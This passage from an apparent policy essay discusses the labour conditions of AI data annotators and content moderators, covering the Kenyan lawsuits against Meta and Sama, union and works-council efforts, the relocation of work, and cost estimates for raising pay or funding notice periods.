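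The clothing industry offers a better model. After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, about 200 brands signed a safety agreement with unions. The unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million towards repairs at its suppliers' factories. Developers could sign a similar agreement on data workers' pay and exposure to disturbing material. Unions could then enforce it without proving that the developer was the workers' employer.

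### The Kenyan cases

Kenyan courts have gone further than most in making a technology company answer for outsourced workers. In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator, sued Meta and Sama over working conditions, and another 43 moderators later brought their own case (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech*, 2026). Motaung says Sama dismissed him for trying to organise a union. The 43 lost their jobs in 2023, when Meta moved its African moderation from Sama to another contractor, Majorel. They allege that Majorel refused to hire them.

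Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was a foreign company and had not hired the moderators. In June 2023 a judge provisionally found that Meta was their main employer, since it supplied the work and the digital workspace, and that Sama was only its agent. The Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that both cases against Meta could proceed. These preliminary rulings did not establish that Meta had mistreated anyone.

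The judge's reasoning could apply to annotators who work in a developer's own software and follow the developer's detailed guidelines. It would be weaker against a developer that bought finished labels from a vendor with its own platform and many clients.

Later claims include a suit by 30 former Meta moderators, who seek an average of 120 million shillings (roughly $930,000) each, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. That is more than 300 years' pay at Sama's latest minimum salary. A court may award far less or nothing, but an injury claim can be worth more to a worker than a small share of profits. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, wants compensation for affected data workers and tighter regulation of outsourcing, according to Ngugi.

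The Kenyan government has reasons to limit such cases. Atieno and colleagues report that Meta's contractor raised its legal troubles with President William Ruto. A bill introduced in 2024 would have made the outsourcing company, rather than its client, responsible for most employment claims. *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), which discusses a separate case, argues that the government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs.

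Kenyan unions have also had some success. A court has ruled that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace, as Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*. The ruling helps most where a client's own staff work in the same building under a good agreement, but an annotator in Nairobi whose client is in California has no such agreement to join.

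### What organised workers ask for

Kenyan moderators formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. The Data Labelers Association in Nairobi campaigns for better pay, mental health care and benefits, and for an end to harsh confidentiality agreements, according to Koebler. Ending those agreements would help with the other demands, because workers who can't discuss a project will struggle to compare pay or find colleagues with the same complaint.

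German employees can elect works councils, and staff at TikTok, Majorel and Telus have done so. An employer needs the works council's agreement to use software that monitors employees' performance, and the council also has a say in working hours and health protection. It normally leaves pay to unions, and it can't decide what a model is for. Freelancers can't vote for a works council, so an annotator hired as a freelancer has to establish that she is an employee before she can benefit.

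Data Workers United, a new international network, held its first event online in late November 2026, and more than a hundred people attended. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that workers at the event called for more visibility and recognition. The DAIR research institute and Superrr in Berlin, which already campaign with data workers, helped found the network. It plans to offer training, support labour disputes and perhaps hold a world congress in autumn 2027. Its money comes from a philanthropic fund linked to eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, so it doesn't yet depend on members' dues and could struggle if the fund stopped supporting it.

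These groups' reported demands don't include a share of profits or a vote on how models behave. Milagros Miceli, DAIR's head of research, complained to Dachwitz that data workers work hardest and benefit least while technology executives grow rich, but named pay, protection and respect as the remedies. This is evidence that the labour-rights view is closer to what organised annotators want now, though it doesn't prove that they would refuse a share. Actors had a union before they won payments for reruns, so annotators could still demand one later.

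Better-paid AI workers have tried to use unions to influence how companies use models. In 2025 about 300 of DeepMind's London staff reportedly sought to join a union, partly to challenge military sales. Their scarce skills and status as employees made it easier for them to raise such an issue than it would be for an annotator on a monthly contract.

### When the work moves

A vendor can warn annotators that they will lose their jobs if there is a dispute, and they have reason to believe it. Meta moved its African moderation to Majorel, and in 2025, after the Kenyan lawsuits had begun, journalists found that moderators in Ghana were doing such work and reporting similar distress. Scale AI's Remotasks stopped operating in Kenya in 2024 with little notice. TikTok announced in 2025 that it would replace about 150 moderators in Berlin with AI and outside contractors, although they had a works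 council and went on strike.

Not all of these cases show retaliation. The Remotasks closure followed no known strike or lawsuit, and companies move work to cut costs or follow demand. Sama told Capital FM only that it had tried and failed to keep the Meta contract that supported 1,108 jobs. Google's motive for leaving Appen after annotators won a raise is uncertain. But a worker deciding whether to join a union has to consider the risk of losing work even if nobody can prove the motive.

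Workers' bargaining power depends on how easily the developer can replace them. OpenAI paid Sama $12 an hour for work that earned the worker about $2. Under a similar contract, doubling the worker's pay to $4 would raise the price by 17 per cent, to $14. For 1,000 people each working 2,000 hours a year, that would add $4 million to the annual cost. If replacements elsewhere would accept $2 and needed 40 hours of training at $12 an hour, moving the work would cost $480,000, which the developer would recover in about six weeks. Dholuo speakers or lawyers who know Kenyan land law would be much harder to replace.

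New supplies of cheap labour also appear when economies collapse. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how Venezuelans became some of the industry's most important workers during their country's crisis. A union in one city can't stop a platform from recruiting in another country where jobs are scarce, so an international minimum standard or a duty on the buyer would help more than a strict law in Kenya alone.

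Higher wages probably have less effect on automation than on relocation. Suppose an annotator earns $15 an hour and judges 30 pairs of answers in that time, so each label costs 50 cents, while a model's label costs one cent. A 20 per cent raise would bring the human label to 60 cents, but it already cost 50 times as much as the model's. A developer that still buys it must want something the model can't supply, and once models can supply that too, even a large pay cut won't keep the annotator employed.

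Labour law can make such losses less sudden. If developers had to fund three months' notice whenever they ended a large contract, Meta would have paid about $790,000 for Sama's 1,108 staff, at Sama's minimum salary of $238 a month. Meta could easily have afforded that, and the workers would have had time to look for other jobs.
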